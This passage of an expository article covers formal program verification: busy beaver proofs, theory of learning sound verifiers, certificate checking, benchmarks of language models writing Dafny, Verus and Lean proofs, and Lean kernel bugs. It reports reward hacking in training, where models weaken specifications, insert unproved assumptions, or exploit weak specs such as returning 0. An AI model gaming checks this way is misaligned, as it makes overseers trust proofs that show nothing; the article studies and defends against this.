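| Prove the machine's behaviour individually | 13 | 0 |
| Convert to a machine already settled | 24 | 0 |
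| Total | 133,005,895 | 48,379,894 |

The loop detector alone settles 96.7 per cent of the machines. It looks for a sequence of states and symbols that occurs twice in a row, with the head either back where it was or at a new edge of the visited tape. In the second case, the machine repeats the same pattern forever while moving along the tape. About 86 per cent of the loops the detector found are of this kind.

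Like the range-tracking verifier in the opening example, the next method considers more situations than the machine can reach. It collects views, each of which records only the current state, the symbol under the head and a few cells on each side. Suppose a view includes three cells on each side, and a machine in state B reads 0 with 011 on its left and 100 on its right. If the instruction is to write 1, move right and enter state C, the new view has 111 on the left, 1 under the head, and 00 followed by an unknown cell on the right. The method adds one view for every right-hand triple seen so far that begins with 00. If the collection stops growing and contains no view in which the machine halts, the machine runs forever. If it contains one, the method returns "unknown", because the machine may never reach that view.

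These two methods and the one for repeated blocks leave 260 machines unsettled, of which 183 halt. For 40 of the others, the proof contains an automaton, a simple device that reads a description of the tape symbol by symbol. In one version, the automaton must reject the starting situation and accept every situation from which the machine would eventually halt. Finding some of these automata took weeks of computer time, but checking them is easy.

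The last 13 machines needed individual proofs. One of them, Skelet #1, enters a repeating pattern only after more than 5 × 10^51 steps, and the pattern takes more than eight billion steps to repeat. Skelet #17 was settled last, with a proof almost 7,000 lines long.

Earlier work relied on methods that were hard to check. In his 1983 proof for four states, Allen Brady settled the remaining machines by inspecting long printouts until he was satisfied that none would ever stop. The five-state proof is written in Coq, a program that checks formal proofs. The proof establishes that each method is sound, then runs the methods on all the machines inside Coq, which takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. A reader who trusts Coq needs to check only a 121-line file that states the theorem and its definitions.

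High accuracy can also be misleading. Suppose a verifier ran each machine for 4,100 steps and answered "runs forever" if it had not halted. It would be wrong about at most 183 of the 181 million machines, or one in a million, but the record holder would be among them, so the verifier's answers would give the wrong value for S(5).

There are about 33 billion machines with six states. When Blanchard and colleagues wrote their 2025 paper, the collaboration's methods and about 2,000 individual proofs had left about 1,214 unsettled, or one in 27 million. At least a dozen of these seem to depend on hard mathematics. The best known, Antihydra, corresponds to a sequence that starts at 8 and replaces each even number x by 3x/2 and each odd number x by (3x − 1)/2, giving 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. Antihydra halts only if the sequence at some point has produced more than twice as many odd numbers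 as even ones. If the numbers were odd or even at random, the probability of this would have more than 224 million zeros after the decimal point, but nobody has proved that it never happens. Blanchard and colleagues warn that this kind of reasoning can fail, since a bad probabilistic model can predict that a machine will certainly halt when it provably never does. They predict that the value of S(6) will never be proved.

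Larger machines can encode well-known open problems. A machine with 25 states halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and one with 748 states halts only if ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics, is inconsistent. If ZF is consistent, the second machine runs forever, but no proof in ZF can show that it does.

### Random programs and written programs

In these results every program of a given size counts equally, but people write only a tiny and very unusual selection of them. Hamkins and Miasnikov point out that the results depend heavily on how programs are counted. For example, far more strings contain syntax errors than form valid C++ programs. If we treat a string with errors as a program that does nothing, then almost every C++ program does nothing, and a verifier can settle nearly all of them by trying to compile them.

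Jockusch and Schupp show that this can happen with any question, however hard. They encode the question in strings that contain only zeros and make "no" the right answer for every other string. An algorithm that answers "no" for strings containing a 1 and doesn't answer for the rest settles all but a vanishing share of strings. But it settles no instance of the original question, so it is useless to users who care only about those instances.

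The opposite can also happen, as with the simplex algorithm, whose hard inputs do not turn up in practice. The programs search_x make up a fixed share of all programs in some languages, but no one writes them for practical use. A programmer usually has a reason to expect that a loop will end or that a variable will stay in range, and that reason may be what a verifier needs for a proof. So a verifier's failure rate on random programs doesn't determine whether its rate on written ones is low.

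## Can a verifier that never errs be learned from examples?

A developer who cares only about the programs people actually write can collect some of them, label each with the right verdict and train a verifier on them. A modest number of examples is often enough if the verifier may err occasionally, but vastly more can be needed if it must never be wrong. This statistical obstacle comes from the limited information in the examples, so a learner with unlimited computing power would face it too.

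### Right, or "I don't know"

In the standard model of learning, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984, the learner receives random examples from an unknown source, each with its correct answer. With high probability, it must produce a rule that is wrong on at most a small share of new examples from the same source. *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully* (Rivest and Sloan, 1988) sets a stricter requirement. The learner must produce a program that answers "yes", "no" or "I don't know" and is both reliable and useful. The program is reliable if every "yes" and every "no" is correct, which is equivalent to soundness. It is useful if it answers "I don't know" on at most a small share of new examples.

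One method is to list all the candidate rules, cross out any that disagree with an example, and answer only when all the remaining candidates agree. Since the right rule is never crossed out, a unanimous answer must be right.

To keep the list short, a teacher breaks a complicated rule into simple lines and teaches one line at a time. Rivest and Sloan use a simplified version of the American tax rule on who counts as a dependant. Each of its seven lines joins two facts or earlier lines with "and" or "or". In later lessons the learner uses an example only if, for each earlier line, all the remaining candidates agree on it. The finished program may still answer "I don't know" about an unusual relative, such as a great-great-great-granddaughter whose parents and grandparents have all died.

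Without such a teacher, a reliable learner can fail to learn even very simple rules. Later work, notably by Jyrki Kivinen, established negative results of this kind. Suppose that a program crashes exactly when its input lies between two unknown numbers a and b, which may be very close or even equal. After a million inputs without a crash, any input the learner has not seen might be the only one that causes a crash. A reliable learner must therefore answer "I don't know" on every new input. A learner that is allowed to err can answer "no crash" every time and will almost always be right.

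The number of examples that ordinary learning needs grows roughly in proportion to the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension of the class of candidate rules. This is the size of the largest set of inputs for which the class contains a rule for every possible pattern of answers. For intervals it is 2. Given any two numbers, there are intervals that contain both, neither, or either one alone, but no interval contains the outer two of three numbers and leaves out the middle one. Ordinary learning therefore needs few examples here, even though there are infinitely many intervals.

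### What it costs to accept no faulty argument

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) apply this theory to verifiers that check step-by-step arguments, called traces, in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. A trace might be a model's explanation of why a program meets its specification. The verifier reads the steps in order and either accepts the trace or rejects it at the first step it classifies as faulty. It cannot answer "unknown", so a rejection does not establish that the trace is faulty. Soundness here means never accepting a faulty trace, and completeness means accepting every correct one.

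If errors are allowed, the learner can choose any candidate that agrees with all the examples. A candidate that is wrong on at least 1 per cent of traces agrees with m random examples with probability at most 0.99^m. With a million candidates, about 1,850 examples make it 99 per cent likely that no such candidate agrees with them all. The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of |H|, the number of candidates in the class. For infinite classes, Balcan and colleagues prove a bound that grows with the VC dimension times the logarithm of the trace length.

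This guarantee covers only traces from the same source as the examples. A language model that is told its fifth step was rejected will probably change that step and try again until the verifier accepts. The revised traces come from a different source, and the repeated attempts give the model many chances to find one of the verifier's errors.

Balcan and colleagues therefore also study a stricter goal, where for most problems the verifier must reject every faulty trace, whatever its source. If each problem has only a few correct traces and the learner sees them all, about log |H| examples are still enough. Any step that departs from all the correct traces must be faulty, so the learner can generate its own examples of errors.

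Learning takes more examples when a problem has many correct traces and the learner sees only one, chosen at random. Balcan and colleagues again use Rivest and Sloan's idea and accept a trace only if every remaining candidate accepts it. The resulting verifier never accepts a faulty trace, but their bound on the number of examples is proportional to the number of candidates, |H|. Suppose the candidates are 1,000 language models, one of which is always right. Finding a model with an error rate below 1 per cent takes about 1,150 examples. The bound for a sound verifier that accepts at least 90 per cent of correct traces on 99 per cent of problems is about 700,000.

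For some classes, no learner can do much better. Suppose all possible traces are divided into 1,000 groups of equal size, and candidate i rejects exactly the traces in group i. One group, chosen at random, is faulty. After 250 correct examples, at least 750 groups are still unseen, and any of them could be the faulty one. A verifier that accepts half of the correct traces must accept traces from about 250 unseen groups, so the chance that it accepts traces from the faulty group is about one in three. This class has a VC dimension of only 1, because no candidate rejects traces from two different groups.

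Other classes are much easier to learn. Suppose there are 100 possible rules of inference, some valid and some not, and each candidate accepts the traces that use only rules from a particular set. There are 2^100 candidates, but the number of examples needed grows with the number of rules, because the learner can accept just the rules it has seen in correct traces. Balcan and colleagues prove that the VC dimension again determines how many examples are needed whenever the class is closed under intersection, meaning that the traces accepted by both of any two candidates are exactly those accepted by some candidate in the class.

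### Learning from one verdict at a time

*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) lets traces arrive one after another in any order, instead of coming from a fixed source. This could happen when a language model reacts to the verifier. The verifier judges each trace, and an expert then reveals the first faulty step, if there is one. The aim is to limit the verifier's total number of mistakes, however many traces arrive.

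If both kinds of mistake count equally, the learner can take a majority vote among the remaining candidates at each step. Whenever the vote is wrong, at least half of them were wrong and can be eliminated. The learner therefore makes at most log₂ |H| mistakes, where H is the initial set of candidates. With 1,024 candidates, that is at most ten mistakes.

A sound learner may need far more corrections. Suppose that a library contains 1,024 lemmas, exactly one of which is false, and that each trace cites a single lemma. Each of the 1,024 candidate verifiers rejects one lemma and accepts the rest. When a lemma first appears, a sound learner must reject it because it might be the false one. If the expert replies that the lemma is true, the learner can rule out only the candidate that rejects it. The learner may therefore reject 1,023 true lemmas before it knows which one is false. Balcan and colleagues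 prove that a sound learner never has to make more than |H| − 1 mistakes, where |H| is the number of candidate verifiers, and this example reaches that limit.

A learner allowed one false acceptance can avoid the 1,023 false rejections by accepting every lemma until the expert points out the false one. After that, it knows the whole answer.

Balcan and colleagues call the permitted number of false acceptances the soundness budget, k. To find the fewest mistakes a learner can guarantee within a budget, they imagine an opponent who chooses the traces and always replies that the learner's verdict was wrong. A tree describes the opponent's plan. For a library of four lemmas, one plan is:

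```
lemma 1 --true--> lemma 2 --true--> lemma 3 --true--> end
   |                 |                 |
 false             false             false
   |                 |                 |
  end               end               end
```

If the learner rejects lemma 1, the opponent replies "true" and moves right. If the learner accepts it, the opponent replies "false" and moves down. For each path, some candidate must agree with all the replies, so that the opponent never breaks the rules of the game. Each branch is one mistake, and a learner with budget k can reach only paths with at most k "false" branches. The plan guarantees as many mistakes as there are branches on the shortest of these paths. With a budget of 0, the only such path is the top one, which has three branches, so the plan guarantees three mistakes. With a budget of 1, the learner can accept lemma 1 and end the game after one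 mistake.

The soundness-completeness Littlestone dimension for budget k is the largest number of mistakes that any plan can guarantee. It adapts a measure that Nick Littlestone introduced for learners whose mistakes all count equally. Balcan and colleagues prove that the dimension equals the lowest limit on total mistakes that a learner can guarantee without making random choices. For the library of 1,024 lemmas, the dimension is 1,023 with a budget of 0 and 1 with any larger budget.

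They also give a formula that bounds the dimension for every finite class. For a million candidates, it gives these limits:

| False acceptances allowed | Limit on total mistakes, for any class of a million candidates |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 1,413 |
| 2 | 181 |
| 3 | 70 |
| 18 or more | 19 |

Learning can be harder when the class of possible verifiers is infinite. Suppose the true verifier depends on an unknown direction in three-dimensional space. Each trace names a plane, and the trace is correct unless the unknown direction lies in that plane. A sound learner must keep rejecting, because each "correct" reply rules out one plane and leaves infinitely many possible directions in every other. A false acceptance would reveal a plane that contains the direction, but the learner would then face the same difficulty within that plane, where an opponent can rule out the possible directions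 one at a time. With a budget of 0 or 1 false acceptances, the learner therefore cannot guarantee any finite limit on its mistakes, but with a budget of 2 it never needs to make more than two mistakes in total.

A user could also assign a weight to each kind of mistake instead of fixing a budget. In the library of 1,024 lemmas, accepting unknown lemmas minimizes the total weight of mistakes if a false acceptance weighs less than 1,023 times as much as a false rejection. Otherwise, rejecting them does.

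False rejections often do little harm, because a language model can propose another step. A model with an even chance of getting each step right has about a one-in-a-million chance of completing a 20-step argument without an error. If it can retry each step until a reliable verifier accepts it, allowing up to 11 attempts per step raises that chance to about 99 per cent. Balcan and colleagues prove that the share of problems on which the combined system returns a faulty argument is at most the share on which the learned verifier makes a false acceptance. If the verifier is sound, the system returns either a correct argument or "I don't know".

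### Why recorded demonstrations are not enough

Having an expert correct the verifier as it learns takes a lot of effort. It is easier to record a language model working with a perfect verifier and train on the recordings. Balcan and colleagues prove that this can require many more examples than expert correction, because the recordings never show what happens after the verifier makes a mistake.

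The example has a small group of n possible steps, a fixed share of which are faulty, and a very large group with only one faulty step. The model usually proposes steps from the large group. If the verifier ever rejects a correct step, the model starts proposing the large group's one faulty step about half the time. A perfect verifier never rejects a correct step, so the recordings never show this change and are unlikely to contain that faulty step.

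A verifier trained on m recordings that rejects most steps it has not seen will also reject a substantial share of correct ones. If it accepts most unseen steps in the large group, it will probably accept the faulty one. In the small group, accepting unseen steps means accepting some faulty ones, while rejecting them sometimes triggers the model's change of behaviour, after which the verifier accepts the faulty step from the large group. Either way, the rate of false acceptances is at least proportional to n/m. A learner that receives corrections while working with the model can reduce the rate to about 1/m, ignoring logarithmic factors, because a single false acceptance is enough to expose the faulty step in the large group. Training on recordings takes about n times as many examples to match that rate.

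Existing data can replace the expert if each problem has only a few correct traces and the data contain them all, because the learner can then check any proposed step by looking it up. Training must still use the steps that the model proposes in response to the learner's own verdicts.

### The right answer must be among the candidates

The guarantees so far assume realizability, which means that the class contains the true verifier, the one that gives the right verdict on every input. Majority voting makes few mistakes because the true verifier always stays on the list, and a unanimous verdict is right because the true verifier gives it too.

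Realizability is false for any undecidable question about the behaviour of all programs. A candidate that computes a verdict for every program always halts, so if its verdicts were all correct, it would decide the question, which is impossible. No class of computable functions therefore contains the true verdict function, whether the class consists of 1,000 language models or every possible setting of a trillion weights. Realizability is more plausible for checking traces, since in a formal proof system a simple program can check whether each step follows the rules.

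Suppose there are three candidate verifiers for deciding whether a program stops. They run the program for a thousand, a million and a billion steps respectively, and answer "runs forever" if it has not stopped by then. Correct examples may eliminate the two with shorter limits, but the third will remain if every halting program among the examples stops within a billion steps. All the remaining candidates will then give the same wrong answer, "runs forever", for a program that stops after a trillion steps.

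Adding a candidate for every possible time limit would prevent this, because for any program that halts, some remaining candidate would run it until it stopped. The remaining candidates would then all answer "runs forever" only when that was true. But to confirm that infinitely many candidates give that answer, the learner would have to determine that the program never stops, which is the original problem.

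The assumption that the class contains a correct verifier can hold if we consider only programs of up to n bits, because the right answers then form a finite table, and a class of every possible table must include the right one. But with that class, examples give no information about other programs. For any program that isn't among the examples, half of the tables that match the examples list "yes" and half list "no", so a reliable learner can answer only for programs whose verdicts it has already been given.

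A developer could instead train on a decidable question, such as whether Dafny accepts a program within a minute. A hypothesis class can then contain the true function, but even a perfect learner would reject every correct program that Dafny doesn't accept in that minute.

A learned verifier can still be sound, because it may abstain on programs it cannot settle. But without realizability, meaning that the true verifier is among the candidates, agreement among them no longer proves that a verdict is right. The 2025 paper by Balcan and colleagues shows that a learner can still do nearly as well as the best candidate. With a million candidates, the standard argument requires about 380,000 examples to come within one percentage point of the best error rate, compared with 1,850 when the true verifier is in the class. If the best candidate is wrong on 3 per cent of traces, the learned verifier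 may be wrong on 4 per cent, and the guarantee doesn't limit how many of those errors are false acceptances. The 2026 paper leaves open whether a learner can have separate guarantees for false acceptances and false rejections when the true verifier is not in the class.

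## Can an unreliable model be made sound by checking its evidence?

A developer who trains a model to give verdicts has no guarantee that any single verdict is right. Testing a piece of evidence is a simpler task than reaching a verdict, and a fixed program can do it. Cousot and colleagues trace this distinction back to Leibniz, who separated the art of judging from the art of discovering. A system can exploit the difference like this:

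```
verify(program P, specification S)
    repeat until the budget runs out:
        get a certificate c from the model
        if the checker accepts c as proof that P meets S:      return "yes"
        if the checker accepts c as proof that P violates S:   return "no"
    return "unknown"
```

Only two lines return a definite verdict, and both run only after the checker has accepted a certificate. If the checker is sound, a bad model, even one trained to deceive, can therefore only make "unknown" more frequent. The reliability of a definite verdict depends on the checker being sound and on S describing what the user wants from P.

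### A certificate for each kind of claim

Does the following loop always end?

```
input x and y      (whole numbers, 0 or more)
while x > 0:
    if y > 0:   y := y − 1
    otherwise:  x := x − 1 and y := 50
```

A certificate for termination is a ranking function, which assigns each state of the program a whole number that is never negative and gets smaller in every round of the loop. The number cannot keep falling forever, so the loop must end. If the model proposes x, the checker rejects it, because x stays the same whenever y is positive. It also rejects x + y, which rises when y goes from 0 to 50. It accepts 51x + y. When y is positive, this value falls by 1. When y is 0, it goes from 51x to 51(x − 1) + 50, which is 51x − 1, so it falls by 1 again. These two cases cover all values of x and y, so the checker doesn't need to run the program.

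For non-termination, the usual certificate is a recurrent set, a set of states that the program can enter and never leave.

```
input x            (a whole number, 1 or more)
while x ≠ 0:
    x := x − 2
```

If x starts at 1, it becomes −1, −3, −5 and so on. No state ever repeats, so a tool that waits for a repeated state would wait forever. The odd numbers are a recurrent set because they include the possible input 1, the loop continues on all of them since none is 0, and subtracting 2 from an odd number gives another odd number. The positive numbers are not a recurrent set, because the loop takes 2 to 0 and stops. The descriptions of endless runs that Sultan and colleagues required from their models serve the same purpose as a recurrent set.

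For safety the certificate is an inductive invariant, like the remainder condition for the four-line program. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, use the example of a search for a value x in an array a:

```
i := 0
while i < length of a:
    if a[i] = x:  return i
    i := i + 1
return i
```

The specification requires the result to be the first position of x, or the length of a if x does not occur. A suitable invariant is "i is between 0 and the length of a, and x occurs nowhere before position i". It holds at the start because there are no earlier positions. If an iteration does not return, a[i] is not x, so the invariant still holds after i increases by 1. If an iteration returns, a[i] is x and no earlier element is, as the specification requires. If the loop ends without returning, i equals the length of a, and the invariant implies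 that x does not occur in a. The invariant also shows that the program never reads outside the array.

Dafny turns each of these steps into a formula, called a proof obligation, and passes it to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which searches for values that make the formula false. If the solver shows that there are none, the obligation holds. An algorithm can decide all such formulas when a program only adds and compares whole numbers, but no algorithm can once the program multiplies variables together. Dafny may therefore reject a valid invariant because its solver stopped without an answer.

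Proof assistants such as Lean avoid this by requiring a proof with every step written out. Users write in a rich programming language, and a program called the elaborator translates it into a very simple one. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) explains that a small core program, the kernel, checks only the simple version. Anyone who trusts the kernel can ignore how the proof was produced. However, the certificate is much longer, and the model has to supply the details that Dafny's solver would have found.

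### What no certificate can reach

As the program g illustrated, every sound checker leaves some true claims without a certificate. In 1978 Stephen Cook showed where this gap arises in the rules that Tony Hoare published in 1969 for proving programs correct. Under Hoare's rule for loops, if a condition I, called an invariant, holds before the loop and each round preserves it, then I holds after the loop, when the loop condition is false. A proof also needs facts that do not mention the program, such as "if i = 0, then x occurs nowhere before position i". Cook proved that if all true facts of this kind can be assumed, and the language for conditions can express the necessary invariants, then Hoare's rules prove every true claim of partial correctness about simple programs with loops. This property is called relative completeness.

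A suitable invariant always exists when the conditions can use addition and multiplication of whole numbers. It is the condition "some number of rounds leads from a possible start to this state", which arithmetic can express. It holds at the start, every round preserves it, and it excludes every state that the program never reaches. The gap is therefore in the arithmetic. No algorithm can supply all its true facts, and a checker has to prove them from a fixed set of axioms. Suppose that the checker works in a theory T, and take a program that looks for a contradiction in T, much as the 748-state machine does for ZF:

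```
k := 0
repeat forever:
    if text number k is a proof of a contradiction in T:  return 700
    k := k + 1
```

If T is consistent, the program never returns 700. The model can propose the invariant "no text is a proof of a contradiction in T". Every round preserves this invariant, because it doesn't mention k, and it rules out returning 700. It remains to prove that the invariant holds at the start, which means proving that T is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory of this strength cannot prove its own consistency, so the checker never accepts the invariant. No other invariant would help, because a proof in T that the program never returns 700 would also prove that T is consistent.

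Trusting the accepted certificates also requires an assumption about T. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) points out that for a claim that something never happens, T only needs to be consistent. If T proved "P never returns 700" and P did return 700, T could also prove that P returns 700 by tracing the finite run step by step, so T would be inconsistent. This single assumption covers every such proof in T, and logicians have studied the consistency of the usual theories for a century.

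A consistent theory can still prove false termination claims. If we add the false axiom "T is inconsistent" to a consistent theory T, the new theory is still consistent, again by Gödel's theorem. But it proves that the program above eventually returns 700, which is false.

### Learning makes the search shorter

Searching through all texts in order of length, as described earlier for proofs in T, needs no training and finds every certificate that exists, given enough time. A model therefore cannot enlarge the set of claims that a checker can confirm. Enlarging that set requires changing the checker, for example by adding an axiom.

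The model can greatly shorten the search. There are about 2^700 texts of 100 characters, so trying them all is infeasible even for a short invariant. If a model writes the right one with probability 1/1,000, it needs about 1,000 attempts on average. Training makes useful certificates more likely without changing what the checker accepts.

Some certificates will always be too long to find. If an algorithm could calculate, for each claim, a maximum length for its shortest proof, we could decide whether the claim is provable by trying every text up to that length. Provability is undecidable for any consistent theory that contains basic arithmetic, so no such algorithm exists. When a system returns "unknown", it may have stopped too early or there may be no certificate, and no general method can determine which.

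### Program checking: testing an answer by asking more questions

The instance checkers mentioned earlier, which Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan proposed in 1989 as "program checkers", question the solver instead of reading a certificate. Let P be a program that is supposed to solve some problem and always stops. A program checker for that problem receives an input x, may run P on any inputs it likes, makes random choices, and satisfies two conditions:

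- If P is right on every input, the checker accepts P's answer on x with probability close to 1.
- If P's answer on x is wrong, the checker reports a fault with probability close to 1.

Repeating the check makes the probability of error as small as the user wants. If P is right about x but wrong on other inputs, the checker may either accept the answer or report that P is faulty. The checker should also take much less time than solving the problem would, since otherwise it could solve the problem itself without using P.

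Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published a method in 1990 that shows how checking a model's evidence can confirm, without a proof, that a bounded program has no violation. Take a program that must never return 700 but does so exactly when its two input bits a and b are both 1. The product a × b is 1 for that input and 0 for the other three, so its sum over all four inputs is the number of violations, which is 1. Suppose a faulty solver returns 0, meaning there is no violation.

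1. The checker asks for the sum over b alone, as a formula in a. The correct formula is a, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 1, which contradicts the solver's total of 0. A solver that remains consistent has to give a wrong formula, such as the constant 0.
2. The checker picks a random number for a, say 5, and asks for the formula in b. The correct one is 5b, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 5, but the previous formula gives 0 at a = 5. The solver again has to give a wrong formula, say 0.
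3. The checker picks a random number for b, say 3, and calculates 5 × 3 = 15 for itself. The solver's formula gives 0, so the checker reports a fault.

The solver escapes only if a random number happens to be one where the wrong formula and the right one agree. Two different formulas of degree d agree on at most d numbers, so this is very unlikely if the checker chooses from a large range. For a program with 200 input bits, the checker needs 200 rounds, although there are 2^200 inputs. (It does the arithmetic modulo a large prime to keep the numbers short.)

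The method requires the solver to answer harder questions than the original one, because it must calculate sums over all inputs as well as report whether a violation exists. Later work extended the method to PSPACE-complete problems, such as whether a program with limited memory ever breaks its specification, and to EXPTIME-complete problems, such as whether a given input causes a violation within a time limit written in binary. Whether any input causes a violation within t steps, with t written in unary, is an NP-complete question. A "yes" answer is easy to check by finding such an input, but nobody knows whether an efficient checker exists for the "no" answers of a solver that can answer only this question.

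The definition is useless for the unbounded halting problem because no program solves that problem. The first condition therefore never applies, and a checker that always reports a fault satisfies both conditions. Certificates can still settle many cases, like the loops above, but not all.

### How well models write proofs

DafnyBench tests whether models can restore loop invariants and other annotations removed from a collection of human-written Dafny programs. In June 2024 the best model, Claude 3 Opus, succeeded on 68 per cent of the programs and did much worse on longer ones. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) reports 89 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1, and 96 per cent counting a success by any tested model. Ma and colleagues let models work with the verifier for up to 20 turns and measured 95.4 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 on part of the collection. The protocols differ, so the last two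 figures aren't directly comparable, but little of this benchmark remains unsolved.

Writing a program together with its proof is harder, and the success rate depends heavily on the language. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, models succeeded on 82.2 per cent of tasks in Dafny, 44.2 per cent in Verus and 26.8 per cent in Lean. Dafny treats numbers as mathematical integers, whereas a Verus proof about ordinary Rust numbers must also show that they never overflow. Lean training data consists mostly of mathematics. In *AlgoVeri* (2026), which tested models on classical algorithms, models kept making syntax and type errors in Verus because they had to follow both Rust's rules and the verifier's. In Lean they often cited lemmas that do not exist. Any sound checker rejects such errors, so they lower the success rate without producing false verdicts.

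In *Not All Invariants Are Equal* (2026), a language model produces training data for smaller models by rewriting the obscure invariants that verification tools generate into shorter, clearer ones. A verifier rechecks the invariants after every rewriting step that might have made them wrong.

According to The Decoder's *Mistral's open-source Leanstral 1.5 aces formal math benchmarks*, the French company Mistral used its Lean model on 57 open-source repositories and found five previously unknown bugs, including an overflow in a Rust library. These are the company's own figures, and they do not measure how many bugs the model missed.

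### Training against the verifier

A verifier can also provide the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model tries many answers and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. Wilf and colleagues had a model write new specifications and solve them, so training needed no human-written solutions. They showed the model examples labelled with the current solver's success rate and had it write new ones at a given difficulty. After training on the solutions the verifier accepted, a small model solved 65.6 per cent of the problems in one of their benchmarks at the first attempt, compared with 34.5 per cent after the same training without new problems.

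Ma and colleagues address two difficulties in this kind of training. If every attempt at a hard problem fails, all the attempts get the same pass-or-fail reward and the model learns nothing from them. A model can also get the reward without solving the problem, by weakening the specification or inserting an assumption that the verifier accepts without proof.

They therefore reward partial proofs. Before training on a problem, they count its obligations in five categories, such as postconditions, safety checks and termination. The reward is a weighted average of the share proved in each category. Suppose a problem has two postconditions, four safety checks and one loop that must end, and the verifier fails to prove one postcondition and one safety check. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, the score is

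(1 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 3/4 + 0.25 × 1) / 1.75 ≈ 0.64.

Because the counts are fixed in advance, a model cannot raise its score by adding easy obligations, such as an invariant that is always true. A complete proof earns 2 extra points. A model loses 1 point and the bonus if it changes the specification, and 3 points if it assumes what the proof should establish. Never submitting an answer scores −1.5, so submitting nothing is better than cheating with an assumption, and submitting a partial proof without cheating is better than either.

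For a 35-billion-parameter model, the share of DafnyBench problems with a verified program and proof rose from 66.1 to 93.5 per cent. A pass-or-fail reward under the same conditions reached 71.0 per cent, and training on finished reference proofs lowered the share to 53.2 per cent. The model improved from 17.2 to 36.6 per cent on Verus problems, although its training included neither Verus nor Rust. Ma and colleagues report the version of each model that did best on the test problems, which probably inflates all the trained results somewhat. The gap between the two rewards is more reliable, because they chose both versions the same way.

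### Correct proofs of the wrong claim

The audit by Ma and colleagues protects a specification from the model, but it does not check whether the specification was adequate to begin with. An experiment in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) rewarded a seven-billion-parameter model for Dafny programs that verified or at least compiled. The average reward on unseen problems rose from 0.022 to 0.581, but inspection of five problems revealed shortcuts. The specification for a task about packing cowbells required only that the result be at least 0, so the model returned 0. Another specification contained a function that calculated the answer, and the model called it. Both programs met their specifications, so Dafny correctly accepted them.

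A repeat of the experiment used a wider collection of problems, after a language model had removed about half of them because their specifications were unfaithful, gave away the answer or were too easy. The reward on unseen problems peaked at 0.247 and fell to 0.097 by the end. Because these problems were different and harder, the result does not measure how much of the earlier gain came from shortcuts.

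Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) show in *Verified but Vacuous* that a verifier's acceptance can mean very little. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce a published method that writes programs in Dafny and then translates them into Python. They counted how many accepted programs had any postcondition, and how many had one that refers to a definition in the separate specification file.

| Share of programs (per cent) | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
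|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny accepts the program | 99.1 | 97.2 | 92.2 |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3 | 9.6 | 10.9 |
| Accepted programs whose postcondition refers to the specification | 1.9 | 2.7 | 2.3 |

For most of these programs, acceptance means that the code is well formed, terminates, and meets other basic obligations, but not that its output is right. The method's prompt includes test cases, but Dafny assumes their expected results during verification and tests them only when the program runs. The last row also excludes some useful postconditions, because a programmer can write a meaningful one without referring to the specification file.

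A program can refer to its specification and still be wrong, because the specification may be too weak. Every program that Vempaty and colleagues' own system accepts refers to its specification, yet 11.5 per cent of those accepted on one set of Rust problems and 14.8 per cent on another failed hidden tests. Weak specifications are a likely cause, though errors in the tests or in the translation to Rust could also explain some failures.

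A specification can be tested like a program. VeriContest, a benchmark for verified Rust, turns the postcondition into a program that checks outputs, then runs it on right and wrong answers. If it accepts a wrong answer, as the cowbell specification would accept 0, the specification is too weak. This catches only mistakes that someone has written a test for. According to *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026), most earlier work only checked whether some program satisfied a specification and did not test the specification directly. When a model writes the specification, the program and the proof, it is also often unclear which of them caused a failure.

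A proof can also concern a simplified copy of the software. Ma and colleagues had a model fix real Python projects and prove the required behaviour in a separate program, written for the Python verifier Nagini. Nagini checked only this program, not the repair. After training, 88.1 per cent of the proofs succeeded, but only 72.5 per cent of the repairs passed the projects' own tests.

### Bugs in the checker

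The remaining assumption is that the checker has no soundness bugs, which are faults that let false claims through. In Lean, such a bug is usually an accepted proof of "False". Anything can be proved from a false statement, so one such bug is enough to prove any claim about any program.

Lean's developers fixed several bugs in 2026. On 22 July Lean (2026) released version 4.32.1 to fix a bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of the OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Sol. To exploit it, an attacker had to run a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, where easier attacks already existed. The bug did not affect comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted sources.

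The next bug was more serious. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture, which remains open, is that repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing odd numbers n by 3n + 1 always leads to 1. According to the developers' account in Tildes' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the disproof exploited a fault in how the kernel handled a certain kind of data type. Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False" three days later, and the developers had a fix within an hour of his report. Lean's developers acknowledged in the notes for version 4.32.2 that the bug could be exploited even through comparator. Lean 4.34.0, released on 14 September, fixed three more soundness bugs that AI systems had found while deliberately attacking the kernel.

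One defence is to check each proof with several independently written kernels. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that a bug in one kernel is unlikely to occur in another. It makes this argument in its account of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found with the company's model Claude and announced on 20 November. The proof takes up about 17 million lines of Lean, more than anyone can read. The organisation that develops Lean ran its checker on the code and declared "full confidence" in the result. The 2026 bugs support the article's argument only in part. Nanoda, an independent checker, did not share the fault behind the Collatz disproof, but Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both that fault and a separate bug in nanoda. For another bug, Lean's developers report that nanoda accepted the same bogus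 proof, although a third checker, lean4lean, probably would not have.

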